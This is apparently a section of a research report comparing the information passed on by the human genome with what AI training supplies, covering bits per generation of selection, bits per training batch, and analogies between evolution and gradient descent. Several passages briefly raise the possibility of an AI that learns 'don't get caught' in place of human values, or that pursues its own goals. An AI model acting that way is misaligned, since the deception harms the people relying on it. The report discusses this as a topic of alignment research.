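Said Achmiz, a reader of Yudkowsky's conversation with Alexander, asked how much the argument depends on its numbers. His alternatives to 7.5 megabytes ranged from 750 kilobytes to 75 terabytes, though the human genome can hold at most 750 megabytes. The table divides each of the quantities above by four possible amounts of inherited information, from the whole genome (750 megabytes) down to Achmiz's smallest figure (750 kilobytes).

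| Quantity | Size | Divided by 750 MB (whole genome) | Divided by 63 MB (preserved DNA) | Divided by 7.5 MB (Yudkowsky's wiring code) | Divided by 750 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A native speaker's English | 1.5 MB | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 |
| An adult's memory, by Landauer's estimate | 125 MB | 0.17 | 2 | 17 | 170 |
| Upper limit from synapses in the cortex | 1.25 TB | 1,700 | 20,000 | 170,000 | 1.7 million |
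| Full list of the cortex's wiring | 125 TB | 170,000 | 2 million | 17 million | 170 million |
| Full list of the brain's wiring | 450 TB | 600,000 | 7 million | 60 million | 600 million |
| Training program of 100,000 lines | 4 MB | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B at 3.6 bits per weight | 182 GB | 240 | 2,900 | 24,000 | 240,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B on disk | 810 GB | 1,100 | 13,000 | 110,000 | 1.1 million |

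Leaving aside the 750-kilobyte column, the ratio of brain to genome ranges from 0.17, for an adult's memory divided by the capacity of the whole genome, to 60 million, for a full wiring list divided by Yudkowsky's wiring code. Both of these ratios compare capacity with content. The full wiring list has 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, while an adult's memory has about 2 to 17 times the content of the inherited message, depending on how much of the preserved DNA we count as wiring code.

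The answer to Achmiz therefore depends on which step of Yudkowsky's argument is in question. No plausible correction to the 7.5-megabyte figure would change the conclusion that genes must specify most of the brain's wiring through general rules, because a full list of the brain's connections would not fit in the genome even if all 750 megabytes coded for wiring.

Yudkowsky's statement that an adult contains far more information than the wiring code depends more on the size assumed for that code. By Landauer's estimate, an adult remembers 170 times as much as 750 kilobytes could hold, but only a sixth of what 750 megabytes could hold. Yudkowsky's example of the spinal cord also depends on the assumed size. One bit for each of its 70 million neurons makes 8.75 megabytes, barely more than 7.5 megabytes. To exceed 750 megabytes, each neuron would have to account for 86 bits. Listing four connections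 per neuron, at 26 bits each, would be enough, but much of that list might follow from a few rules.

The size of the wiring code matters most for the idea that innate social feelings must be simple. In Yudkowsky's account, real kindness took less information to encode than detailed knowledge of when to betray someone. A wiring code of 750 kilobytes could hold less than half the information in a native speaker's English, and a detailed guide to betrayal might well be too long for it. If the code had 750 megabytes, it could hold nearly 500 times as much information as a native speaker's English, and lack of space would be a weak reason for selection to prefer kindness. Yudkowsky gave Alexander no estimate of how many bits kindness or such a guide would need, so we can't say at what size the argument would fail.

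Yudkowsky contrasts the wiring code with the much larger set of numbers that gradient descent adjusts. This contrast holds at every size in the table, because even if the wiring code were 750 megabytes, Llama 3.1 405B could store 240 times as much. But Yudkowsky is comparing what a person inherits with what a network has learned. The program that engineers write before training is often smaller than 7.5 megabytes.

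## What in AI training corresponds to the genome?

People have their genomes before they learn anything. In AI, the genome could correspond to the program engineers write before training starts, or to the weights that training sets before anyone uses the model. Another possibility is that nothing corresponds to the genome, because gradient descent changes the finished network directly, without going through a short set of instructions for building it. The bottleneck claim depends on this choice, because the program is small and the weights hold far more information.

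Writers on AI have used all three options. The sizes in the table are for Llama 3.1 405B at 3.6 bits per weight and for a training program of 100,000 lines. During in-context learning, a trained model adapts to the text in its input without any change in its weights.

| In evolution | Standard comparison | Genome as code | Genome as weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers | Gradient descent |
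| Genome | No counterpart | Training program, with its reward function | Trained weights |
| Learning within a lifetime | No separate counterpart | Training | In-context learning |
| Adult brain | Trained model | Trained model | Trained model partway through a long text |
| What the outer process passes on | Everything in the weights (182 GB) | The program (4 MB) | Everything in the weights (182 GB) |

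### The standard comparison

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes examined the standard comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. Byrnes listed three conditions that would have to hold for AGI to arise as human intelligence did. An outer algorithm has to search automatically for an inner one. The outer algorithm has to do most of the design work, so that engineers can't tell how the result works by looking at it. And the inner algorithm has to work on its own once found, as people can think about a hard question without waiting for evolution to improve their descendants.

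Byrnes expected AGI to violate at least one of these conditions, mainly because automated search is poorly suited to designing learning algorithms. Search works well for a program that recognises trucks in photographs, which needs more details about how trucks look than anyone could write down but can be tested thousands of times a second. A learning algorithm rests on a few general principles that people can write down, and testing one can occupy a supercomputer for weeks. If every candidate had to build up its understanding of the world from nothing, as a baby does, a single test might take a year. The search would then gain only dozens of bits in the time engineers have, which is too little to invent a new way of learning.

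As a counterexample, one commenter cited an evolutionary search by Co-Reyes and colleagues that rediscovered temporal-difference learning, in which a learner corrects each prediction of future reward using the next one. Byrnes replied that the search had supplied one formula, worth at most 104 bits by his calculation, and that running the resulting algorithm would also take many thousands of lines of code written by people. Co-Reyes and colleagues had also deliberately made the set of possible formulas wide enough to include known methods.

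GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is harder for Byrnes to explain. It can often do a new task when its input includes a few examples. Gradient descent produced the mechanism behind this ability while training the network to predict text, without any engineer designing it. Byrnes conceded that GPT-3 learns in a sense, but he doubted that this kind of learning could be enough for AGI. Another commenter argued that training also settles a network's large-scale organisation, such as which parts handle vision and which handle language, much as selection settled the layout of the brain. If so, gradient descent does part of what selection did for animals.

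The standard comparison compares the network's weights with the genome, which preserves the contrast behind the bottleneck claim. But it also assumes that the trained model corresponds to an adult brain. If so, the count of information should include what the adult has learned as well as the genome.

### The genome as code

Byrnes prefers to match the genome with the code repository that engineers write to train and run an AI. For an AI that plays Pac-Man, the training corresponds to a person's lifetime of learning, and the trained player corresponds to an adult's way of thinking and acting. Engineers take the place of natural selection, so Byrnes writes, "This is intelligent design, not evolution!" CuriousApe11's proposal to pair gradient descent with the brain's learning rules fits the same scheme. One commenter wanted to include selection as competition among software, in which programmers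 copy the code that works best and abandon the rest over thousands of days.

Several readers of Yudkowsky's conversation with Alexander thought of the 7.5 megabytes in this way. One expected them to contain several learning algorithms, the layout of the networks those algorithms train, settings such as how fast each part learns, the reward function, and a collection of reflexes and housekeeping tasks such as regulating the heartbeat. He thought AI engineers put more or less the same kinds of things into their repositories. He couldn't tell what else Yudkowsky imagined the 7.5 megabytes held, unless it was millions of individual weights.

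If the genome corresponds to the training code, the count of information passed to the learner changes, because training data isn't information from the designers. Identical twins who grow up apart, one in Norway and one in Korea, have the same genome but speak different languages, so selection can't have produced that difference. Similarly, if a company runs one training program twice, once on Norwegian text and once on Korean, the two sets of weights will differ almost everywhere, even though the engineers wrote the same code. The differences between the models came from the people who wrote the texts.

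Engineers contribute some information by choosing the training data. If they decide for each of 1,000 websites whether to include it, they contribute at most 1,000 bits, while the pages on those sites may contain billions. Parents who pick a school for their child similarly influence what the child learns without supplying the content of the lessons. The line between the design and the data is less clear when engineers write training examples themselves to give a model a certain manner or set of principles. The content of those examples comes from the engineers, so a full count of the information they contribute would have to include it.

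Apart from such examples, evolution and AI developers each specify their learner in a few megabytes, and the person or language model acquires most of its knowledge afterwards, from experience or training data. The contrast behind the bottleneck claim therefore largely disappears.

The two messages can still differ in content. Byrnes thought engineers would probably write a learning algorithm somewhat like the one he believes most of the cortex runs. He expected them to mostly ignore the rest of the brain, including the circuits that calculate rewards, and put in their own reward function, "starting with whatever is easy and obvious". An AI doesn't need circuits for regulating a heart or flinching at large spiders. It could therefore have very different goals from a person even if its program were as long as the human wiring code. This report later considers whether that makes the human case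 more or less worrying as a precedent for AI goals.

The match between a lifetime and a training run is also imperfect. What an animal has learned dies with it, as Pope stressed, whereas engineers can copy a trained model's weights and continue training from there. Brains also keep learning throughout life, while engineers usually stop changing a model's weights before they release it. Byrnes illustrates this with someone who believes that demand falls when prices rise, and then reads that many studies have found no unemployment caused by minimum wages. A person works out a more careful view in the same way whether this happens at school or twenty years later at work. Training would adjust GPT-3's weights if the conflict appeared in its training data, but after training GPT-3 could only respond to the conflict within the text it was reading.

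### The genome as weights

*Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, by the AI researcher Jacob Buckman, starts from differences in how people and networks learn. A language model reads several orders of magnitude more text in training than a person with similar command of the language ever sees. Teaching it a new skill by gradient descent takes a large dataset, while people can learn from an explanation or a handful of examples. Training a model on a new skill can also ruin an old one, which rarely happens to people.

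Some researchers take these differences as signs that neural networks are inadequate, but Buckman thinks they are wrong to compare training with human learning. He matches gradient descent with evolution and in-context learning with human learning. He says evolution, like gradient descent, was slow and compressed an enormous amount of experience into DNA. It can also lose old abilities, and one of his readers gave the example of our ancestors losing the ability to breathe underwater. A trained model adapts to a prompt within seconds, as a person adapts to an explanation. Buckman adds that evolution follows a gradient too, under certain assumptions.

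Buckman also describes a weakness in his proposal. A large language model has more parameters than human DNA has room for, and at the start of a conversation it can already do far more than a newborn baby. He concludes that engineers may be putting more information into weights than DNA contains. A reader replied that a network's real core is probably much smaller than its parameter count suggests. But the core of Llama 3.1 405B would fit into a human genome only if it were less than half a per cent of what the model can store.

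Matching the genome with weights therefore keeps the contrast behind the bottleneck claim and makes its meaning clear. A language model begins each conversation with much of the knowledge it will need, whereas a baby is born with almost none. Byrnes knew of no precedent in nature for a learner that starts with extensive knowledge and keeps adding to it without limit. In his view, people and other animals are born with instincts, some of them impressive, but without any connected set of ideas about the world.

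He also saw a difficulty in training such a learner. If engineers train a model to read a biology textbook and answer questions on it, the model could succeed by learning from the book as it reads or by already knowing biology. In the second case, training would do little for its ability to learn. By Byrnes's reasoning as well as Ngo's, humans avoided this problem because their genome was too small to store the textbook's contents.

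GPT-3 is evidence that the difficulty can be partly overcome, because in training it acquired both a large store of facts and some ability to learn from examples. Byrnes and his commenters disagreed about how far that ability could go. During a conversation, a model holds new information in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes from the text, while its weights stay fixed. Byrnes compared this to a person seeing a hat made of bananas for the first time and understanding it at once by combining what they know about hats and bananas. He thought learning linear algebra was different, because each idea builds on others that were new a week earlier, and people can't learn that way without changing their synapses.

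One commenter suggested that an AI could write new knowledge into an external memory instead of changing its weights, much as people do much of their hardest thinking on paper. Byrnes doubted that notes would be enough. An experienced bicycle mechanic knows thousands of things about chains and gears, and the right one comes to mind when it is needed. A long list of notes lacks this organisation, so he expected a model to miss more and more as the list grew. They agreed that the crux was whether an AI could match people on a wide range of tasks without editing its own weights after training. The commenter thought it probably could, and expected engineers to retrain such systems every few days or more.

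### Would the same structure and data give the same result?

Alexander asked Yudkowsky whether copying the brain would be enough. He imagined an engineer who builds a network the size of the brain, gives it the brain's "structural parameters" and trains it on the same data, and he asked whether it would learn "don't steal", as most children do, or only "don't get caught stealing". Alexander expected the same result as in a child, perhaps by definition, because the brain's structure already reflects whatever selection did to it. Once we know that structure, the evolutionary history adds nothing to the prediction. Yudkowsky thought copying the brain would obviously not be enough.

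Yudkowsky and Alexander had different questions in mind. Yudkowsky took Alexander to mean a network of the right size that learns by gradient descent from what a person sees in a lifetime, and he objected that this data isn't in the right format. Gradient descent needs an error to reduce. Text supplies one because each prediction can be checked against the actual next word. A child sees, hears and is perhaps scolded, but isn't given the correct movements for each muscle. The brain can learn from this experience because it has its own learning rules and reward function. Alexander's "structure" has to include these, and a network that merely has the right size lacks them.

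Alexander then dropped the question because he decided he had overlooked that selection and childhood learning happen at different times through different algorithms, while in AI both happen in the same step. Several readers thought he had been right the first time. The AI researcher Alex Turner held that evolutionary history adds no information once the learner's settings and data are known. Another reader called the answer "tautologically yes", as long as the structure includes the training algorithm and the learner's initial state. Others questioned whether AI combines the two kinds of learning in one step, since engineers design a network before they train it.

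The readers are right about the logic. Two calculators with the same circuits show the same answer to the same keystrokes, whichever factory made them. Chance also affects a brain, so the exact result might vary, but two brains with the same structure and inputs would have the same odds of ending up honest. This follows from what "same structure" means, so it is true of any learner, whether the genome has 7.5 megabytes or 750.

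Even so, the tautology limits what can count as an explanation. Selection can affect a child only through what the child inherits and the surroundings it grows up in. "People evolved to be kind, and AIs didn't" is therefore incomplete until someone names a part of the structure or data that people have and AIs lack. If someone can describe that part precisely, an engineer could in principle build it.

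Alexander asked why researchers couldn't find out how evolution had implemented human morality and then build AIs with the same design. Yudkowsky answered that no loss function would produce an evolved human, as if gradient descent had to do the work of selection. But as one reader objected, Alexander hadn't asked gradient descent to find the 7.5 megabytes. Alexander was treating the genome as code that engineers would write themselves, and training would take the place of childhood.

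Yudkowsky has a stronger case on the practical question, because nobody knows the brain's structure well enough to write it into a program. Alexander wondered whether concern for other people's pain could come from settings such as how many neurons each neuron connects to, or how much more likely neurons are to connect to nearby ones. Yudkowsky thought it ultimately does come from such settings, but not in a simple way.

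A nearly correct copy might not be good enough either. According to *You Are What You Eat* (2025), aligning an AI by choosing its training data requires understanding how data shapes a network's internal structure and how that structure determines its behaviour in new situations. The paper draws on a theory of statistical learning in which learning can favour a simple, less accurate model over a more accurate but complicated one. Human values are complicated, so many sets of training data might lead a network to learn a simpler and dangerous substitute. An engineer with a perfect record of a child's experience, but only a rough copy of the child's brain, could still produce a system that learned "don't get caught" instead of human values.

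A child's experience would also be hard to copy. Babies affect what they see by where they look, and their smiles and cries partly determine what they hear from adults. A network with a slightly different structure would look elsewhere and get other responses, so its data would soon differ from the child's. Training it on a recording of the child's experience would keep the data the same, but the network couldn't learn what its own actions would have led to.

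Screening off makes evolutionary history redundant only for someone who already knows the structure, so the history is still some evidence for anyone who doesn't. A biologist who has never seen the wiring behind the taste for sugar can still predict the taste from how scarce sugar was for our ancestors. Yudkowsky's reasoning about reputation and favours among early humans is likewise a legitimate way to guess what is innate. We can't use it to infer directly what is in an AI, which has no ancestors that lived in such groups.

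### Which matching suits current systems

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, gradient descent adjusts the weights so that the model predicts a vast collection of text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a reward function scores the attempts, and gradient descent makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. People then use the finished model, often giving it long documents or a long record of its own earlier work.

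Pretraining resembles selection, as the standard comparison suggests, in that it builds mechanisms no engineer designed. But comparing the genome to code describes pretraining better when tracing where the information in the weights came from.

The same match fits reinforcement learning, in which engineers decide what to reward and the model learns from the consequences of its actions. The AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut used to match evolution with gradient descent and lifetime learning with in-context learning, as Buckman does. He found another parallel once developers began to use reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, developers train a network called the reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to train the language model. Sourbut compared the reward model to the more hard-coded parts of the brain and the language model to the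 parts that learn more flexibly.

His example also shows that how much information we attribute to the designer depends on when we say learning begins. A reward model can have billions of weights, which take up far more than 7.5 megabytes, and the language model it trains has already been through pretraining. If we say learning begins with reinforcement learning, the model inherits everything it learned from text, whereas if we say it begins with pretraining, the model inherits only a program of a few megabytes.

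Buckman's proposal seems to fit long-context use best. A model that reads the manual for an unfamiliar programming language and then writes working code in that language has learned something without changing its weights. It starts the next conversation without that knowledge unless someone supplies the manual again. As a model's input grows longer and includes notes it wrote earlier, in-context learning can do more of what synaptic change does in people.

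One of Byrnes's commenters fit these stages together by matching three levels on each side. Selection corresponds to the design of a program, the long development of a brain to the program's training, and the brain's work on a particular task to the model's work on a particular prompt. This is the best overall match for current systems. The genome still corresponds to the code, and in-context learning gets its own place, close to working memory. By this match, engineers pass on no more than selection does. A released model starts its first conversation with far more knowledge than a baby has at birth, but it got that knowledge from its training data.

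## How much can each process learn per step?

The genome's size limits how much information selection can store in it, but selection also has to add that information generation by generation. If it adds only about one bit per generation, it can have added very little to the human genome since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, however much the genome can hold. Gradient descent also adds information to a network's weights step by step, but its steps take seconds instead of decades.

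Under certain assumptions, selection is a noisy form of gradient descent. Both processes then move in the same direction on average, but they differ in how much of each step is useful and how much information guides it.

### Selection as noisy gradient descent

The toy network with two weights can show the connection. It started with w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1, an error of 1, and derivatives of −4 and −2. Suppose nobody can compute the derivatives. Instead, each weight mutates by 0.01, up or down at random, and mutants with a lower error survive more often:

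| Change in w₁ | Change in w₂ | Error | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.94 | 80% |
| +0.01 | −0.01 | 0.98 | 60% |
| −0.01 | +0.01 | 1.02 | 40% |
| −0.01 | −0.01 | 1.06 | 20% |

If a mutant dies, its parent's weights stay in use, which counts as no change. The average movement over the four equally likely mutants is:

for w₁: (0.8 + 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2) × 0.01 ÷ 4 = 0.002

for w₂: (0.8 − 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.2) × 0.01 ÷ 4 = 0.001

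The first weight rises twice as much as the second, just as it did when gradient descent used the derivatives.

The same holds for any number of weights. When a mutation is tiny, the change in the error is close to a sum with one term per weight, namely that weight's change times its derivative. The chance of survival falls as this sum rises. To find how one weight moves on average, we multiply its change by the chance of survival and average over all possible mutations. The terms for the other weights cancel, because those weights go up as often as down whatever this one does. Only the weight's own derivative remains:

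average movement = −b × σ² × derivative

Here b is how steeply survival falls as the error rises, and σ² is the average squared size of a mutation. In the toy network b is 5 and σ² is 0.0001, which again gives 0.002 and 0.001.

In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021) showed that small random mutations, filtered by a rule borrowed from physics, move the weights on average as gradient descent would. The rule keeps every mutation that lowers the error and keeps one that raises it by ΔU with probability e^(−βΔU), so fewer harmful mutations survive when β is larger. The equivalent learning rate is βσ²/2, where σ is the standard deviation of the mutations. If the rule rejects every harmful mutation, the weights still follow the gradient on average, but the average step is equally long on steep and gentle slopes.

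Whitelam and colleagues also trained networks by both methods to reproduce a sine wave. The larger network had eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters. Individual mutating networks were scattered around the one trained by gradient descent, but their average was almost identical to it. When the mutations were larger, the average no longer matched.

Selection in nature meets none of the conditions for this result exactly:

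- The score for a given genome never changes. In nature, longer legs help a wolf less if its prey evolves to run faster. This resembles training a game-playing program against copies of itself more than training on fixed data.
- The genome consists of numbers that can change by any small amount. DNA has four bases and nothing in between.
- Mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction. Real mutations favour some changes over others, so even the average movement can stray from the gradient.
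- Each mutation takes over or dies out before the next one arises. Real populations carry many mutations at once. The result can survive this if organisms mix their genes freely and each mutation has too small an effect to interfere with the others.
- The score depends directly on the numbers that mutate.

Gradient descent is noisy in practice too, because developers estimate the gradient from one batch of text at a time. If a batch happens to contain many recipes, the weights that help to predict recipes move together. Mutations change each weight independently, so their noise has no such pattern.

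Mutation also becomes less efficient as networks grow. If each of N weights changes by about σ, the mutation's length is about σ√N, by Pythagoras's theorem. Under the rule that rejects every harmful mutation, the average movement along the gradient is only σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, however large N is. Almost all the rest of the mutation is in directions that barely affect the error. A small gradient descent step of the same length is entirely along the gradient, so it lowers the error about 2.5√N times as much. That is about 24 times as much for a network with 90 weights, 217 times for one with 7,489, and 1.6 million times for Llama 3.1 405B.

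Midler and Vazquez (2026) note that genetic algorithms, which mutate a population of networks and breed from the best performers, can still learn complex tasks about as well as gradient descent. But they add that all the improvement in these algorithms comes from selection, as if an animal's synapses never changed during its life.

In a real animal, a mutation might change how strongly a protein binds to DNA. The embryo then develops a slightly different brain, which learns for years, and only the resulting behaviour affects how many offspring the animal has. So even if all the other assumptions held, the equivalence would apply only to genes. Selection would push gene frequencies, but not individual synapses, toward more offspring. Pope counts many billions of learning steps in a single generation of animals, but only one slight shift in the balance of inherited traits. The mathematics therefore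 supports comparing gradient descent with selection on genes, but gives no reason to expect a trained network to resemble an adult brain.

### How many bits selection adds in a generation

Most species produce more young than can survive to breed. In Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a pair has 16 young, of which two must survive on average to keep the population the same size. Choosing 2 out of 16 narrows the possibilities by a factor of eight, which is three bits (log₂ 8 = 3). Yudkowsky estimates roughly one bit per generation for mammals, the equivalent of choosing 2 out of 4. Many mammals have more than four young, but selection doesn't perfectly remove the least fit. That one bit is the total for all the genes under selection in the whole population.

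Suppose two independent genes each come in a good and a bad version, and the two versions are equally common. If half the population dies before breeding, those deaths could at best remove everyone with the bad version of one gene. The good version would then go from 50 to 100 per cent, a gain of one bit. Removing the bad versions of both genes in the same generation would require three quarters of the population to die.

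If our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees six million years ago and had a new generation every twenty years, they have gone through 300,000 generations since. At one bit per generation, selection could have added 300,000 bits, or 37.5 kilobytes, which is about the size of a 1,000-line computer program.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura had already arrived at one bit per generation in 1961, defining a generation as the time a population takes to double. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript*, Worden (2022) defends a similar limit that he derived in 1995. He counts information in bodies and behaviour instead of in DNA. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and selection leaves only blue, the species gains one bit. It also gains one bit if selection halves the spread of its members' weights around the average, from 10 kilograms to 5.

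Worden calculates that a species with n young per pair can gain at most about log₂(n/2) bits per generation in the long run, which is one bit for four young and three bits for sixteen. Some of that goes to the immune system and the rest of the body, so he expects the brain to gain less than one bit per generation. At that rate, the human brain's design would have gained less than 12.5 kilobytes over the 100,000 generations of the past two million years. Worden concludes that this is very little compared with the design information mammalian brains already had. He concedes that his mathematics was not rigorous.

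A species can exceed this limit for a while. Worden imagines moles whose eyes no longer develop because one gene has switched them off, although the genome still contains the instructions for making an eye. If their descendants moved above ground, reversing the switch could bring back this complicated organ within a few generations.

The physicist David MacKay reached a much higher limit in 1999, using a model in which each position in the genome is either good or bad and fitness is the number of good ones. With 10,000 positions, individuals in a random population have 5,000 good ones on average, with a standard deviation of 50. If the less fit half dies, the survivors average 5,040.

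Without sex, children are near copies of the survivors, so the variation soon runs out and further gains depend on new mutations. MacKay found that such a population gains at most about one bit per generation. With sex, each child gets a random mixture of its parents' positions. This restores most of the variation, and killing the worse half of the next generation adds about 30 more good positions.

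However, the number of good positions is not the number of bits gained. After one generation, each position has a 50.4 per cent chance of being good. Measured by how far the odds have moved from chance, the whole genome has gained only about half a bit. Each further shift adds more bits as the odds move away from even. In a large population, nearly all the positions become good after roughly 250 generations. The genome then holds nearly 10,000 bits, an average gain of about 40 per generation.

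The gain is large because selection acts on all positions at once, and the standard deviation grows with the square root of their number. A population whose genome has G positions can gain on the order of √G bits per generation. Worden takes 100 million bits as a rough size for the human genome, which gives up to about 10,000 bits per generation.

Worden calls the assumption behind this result absurd. Whether a protein works depends on how it folds, and folding is not a sum of separate contributions from each base. A cell also depends on chains of chemical reactions in which every step needs its own enzyme. Fitness then behaves more like a product than a sum, and one useless enzyme makes that product zero. An eye or a brain also works only if many parts fit together. Worden adds that good versions of genes are rare, so a species may need many generations just to find one.

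MacKay's model can still hold when fitness effects multiply. If each good position raises fitness by 1 per cent, individuals with the most good positions are still the fittest, and selection can improve many positions at once. The zeros are the main difficulty, because selection can't favour one part at a time if each is worthless without the others. MacKay's model therefore suits adjustments to something that already works, while Worden's objections apply best to new mechanisms. Adjustments of this kind may be common, since many traits depend on large numbers of genes with small effects.

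Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit that explains much of the disagreement. They measure how far selection changes the odds of each possible outcome from what chance alone would give. The gain per generation is at most

k × N × C

where N is the size of the population and C measures, in bits, how unequal its members' expected numbers of offspring are. If half the population can't breed and the other half has equal chances, C is one bit. The factor k is 1 without sex, or 2 if selection acts on both parents of each child.

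Kimura and Worden in effect allowed C bits for the whole population, whereas this bound allows C bits for each parent chosen. The bounds differ because the earlier calculations left out luck. Suppose a new version of a gene appears in one member of an asexual population of 100. Even if it is useless, it has a 1 in 100 chance of eventually taking over. Selection could make it certain to take over by preventing every other member from breeding. That would gain log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits, but C would also be 6.6 bits, so each unit of C would yield only one bit. A slight advantage makes the takeover only a little more likely, but it requires such small differences in number of offspring that each unit of C can yield up to N bits.

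Hledík and colleagues give an example with about 10,000 breeding individuals and a C of only 0.03 bits. With sexual reproduction, the limit is 2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that would be enough to specify 10 per cent of the human genome. They doubt this happened, because some of the selection was probably strong, and so less efficient, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

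| Assumptions | Most bits per generation | Most after 300,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| One bit shared by the whole population | 1 | 37.5 KB |
| Weak selection on many genes, 10,000 breeding individuals | 600 | 22.5 MB |
| Fitness adds up over 100 million positions, with sex | about 10,000 | 12.5 MB, once every position is good |

Mutation also destroys information, so selection has to keep repairing the genome. Starting from a limit of one bit per generation, Yudkowsky calculated that the human genome could maintain at most 25 megabytes. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution* acknowledges that a computer simulation contradicted his calculation, though this doesn't show that the genome holds more. Sex helps here as well, because it can combine several harmful mutations in one individual, whose death removes them all. In Hledík and colleagues' simulation of 40 individuals with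 1,000 genes, selection maintained 88 bits although C averaged only 0.0012 bits per generation. In a larger simulation, populations without recombination maintained less information at the same C.

Yudkowsky and Soares's "handful of bits" per generation is plausible, because the higher figures are limits and actual selection may have fallen far short of them. But such a low rate isn't mathematically necessary, which also makes Worden's conclusion about the human brain less secure. At 600 bits per generation, 100,000 generations could add 7.5 megabytes, as much as Yudkowsky assumed for the brain's entire wiring code.

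### How many bits training supplies

In pretraining, a language model learns from every token of text. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of p, that token supplies log₂(1/p) bits of new information. This is zero bits for a probability of one, one bit for a half, two bits for a quarter and about ten for one in a thousand.

Suppose each token provides two bits on average and a batch contains a million tokens. One step of gradient descent then has 2 million bits, or 250 kilobytes, to learn from. At one bit per generation, selection would need 2 million generations to provide as much.

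Most of this information doesn't stay in the weights. The model with 8 billion weights that Morris and colleagues mention could store only one bit for every 520 tokens of its training text. A batch of a million tokens would therefore add fewer than 2,000 bits to the weights on average. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a thousand batches teach a model more than a thousand generations add to the genome. How much more depends on the limit for selection. A batch adds almost 2,000 times as much as a generation if the limit is one bit per generation, but only about three times as much if it is 600 bits.

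Reinforcement learning can supply far less information than pretraining. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens of working on a maths problem, and a program checks only whether the final answer is right. The model wrote the working itself, so the only new information is the result of the check, which is worth at most one bit. In pretraining, 10,000 tokens at two bits each would supply 20,000 bits.

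The verdict is worth a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. If p is now the chance of success, the average is

p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p))

The verdict on an attempt supplies 0.47 bits on average at a success rate of 10 per cent, and 0.08 bits at 1 per cent. A success at 1 per cent supplies 6.6 bits, but 99 attempts in 100 fail, and each failure supplies almost no information because it was expected. If the model always fails or always succeeds, the verdict supplies no information.

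A simple training method makes every token of a successful attempt slightly more likely and every token of a failed one slightly less likely. It adjusts a decisive step and several useless digressions equally if they occur in the same attempt. The effect on the useless parts averages out only over many attempts, much as the harmless mutations that happen to accompany a good one average out over many generations.

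Developers can get more information from each attempt in several ways. A score with 16 equally likely levels supplies four bits instead of one. A checker that judges each of twenty steps separately can supply up to twenty bits. If a stronger model writes full solutions and the weaker model learns to predict them, every token supplies information, as in pretraining. The information from an attempt is harder to measure when the model reads error messages or web pages, because that text also supplies information and can affect how the model's weights change.

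Among kinds of AI training, pass-or-fail reinforcement learning is closest to selection in how much information it supplies. An animal makes many choices during its life, but selection responds only to how many offspring it has. When half the population breeds, the limit derived by Hledík and colleagues allows about one bit for each parent chosen. Similarly, a training step based on 1,000 attempts can get at most 1,000 bits from the pass-or-fail results. People's judgements about which of two answers is better also supply at most one bit each. Pretraining and learning from written solutions supply information at every token, so they resemble selection much less.

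Even so, gradient descent uses its few bits differently from evolution. In evolution, genes change at random, and selection keeps the changes whose carriers do well. In reinforcement learning, the model randomly varies what it writes, and the computer calculates how changing each weight would make a successful attempt more likely. The randomness is in the actions instead of the weights, so a larger network doesn't need more luck merely because it has more weights. Whitelam and colleagues cite work in which evolutionary methods competed with gradient descent on hard reinforcement learning problems, which is less surprising when every method gets so little feedback.

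Learning can change behaviour a lot even when the information rate is low. If a model already knows French and English, one bit is enough to choose which one it answers in. Similarly, in Worden's example of moles, a single genetic change could restore an eye that took far more than one bit to evolve. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that has already learned a great deal from text, so a few thousand verdicts may be enough to bring out or suppress abilities that would take far more information to build.

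### Does changing every weight at once help?

Gradient descent can adjust billions of weights in one step, while Yudkowsky describes natural selection as adding one mutation at a time, each of which must be useful before it can spread. Gradient descent might therefore build mechanisms whose parts are useless until all of them are in place, and so reach designs that selection could not, perhaps including networks that plan towards their own goals.

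But a derivative also measures what happens when one weight changes and the others stay put. Consider a chain of two parts:

output = w₁ × w₂ × input

If the input and the right answer are both 1 and both weights start at 0, the derivative for w₁ is −2 × (1 − 0) × w₂, which is zero because w₂ is zero. The derivative for w₂ is likewise zero because w₁ is zero. Gradient descent therefore never moves either weight, although raising both would reduce the error.

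If both weights start at 0.1, the output is 0.01 and each derivative is −2 × 0.99 × 0.1 = −0.198. With a learning rate of 0.05, both weights rise to about 0.11. The derivatives then grow in magnitude, and the weights keep rising together. Developers normally start a network with small random weights, so most parts have some slight effect from the beginning. Having this initial effect matters as much as changing all the weights at once.

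Selection can escape from the starting point where gradient descent gets stuck. A mutant that raises both weights from 0 to 0.1 does slightly better than its parent, so it can spread. Whitelam and colleagues' result doesn't cover this case, because it holds only for mutations too small for such combined effects to matter. But the right mutations rarely arise together. If each occurs in one birth in a million, both occur in one birth in a trillion. Alternatively, the first may spread by luck while still useless and be common by the time the second arises.

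In a sexual population, selection can act on many genes at once, rather than on one mutation at a time. In Hledík and colleagues' simulation, it shifted the frequencies of 1,000 genes together, each by a small amount. A single mutation can also alter millions of synapses at once, for example by changing how readily one type of neuron connects to its neighbours.

Gradient descent's clearest advantage is therefore speed. When many parts already have slight effects, it can adjust all of them to one another in the same step, without waiting for suitable mutations to arise and spread. This may let it finish mechanisms that selection would take too long to build. But if a part has no effect until another part exists, its derivative is zero, so the gradient does not favor building it, even though every other weight can change in the same step.

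## Why does each generation start learning afresh, and what did culture change?

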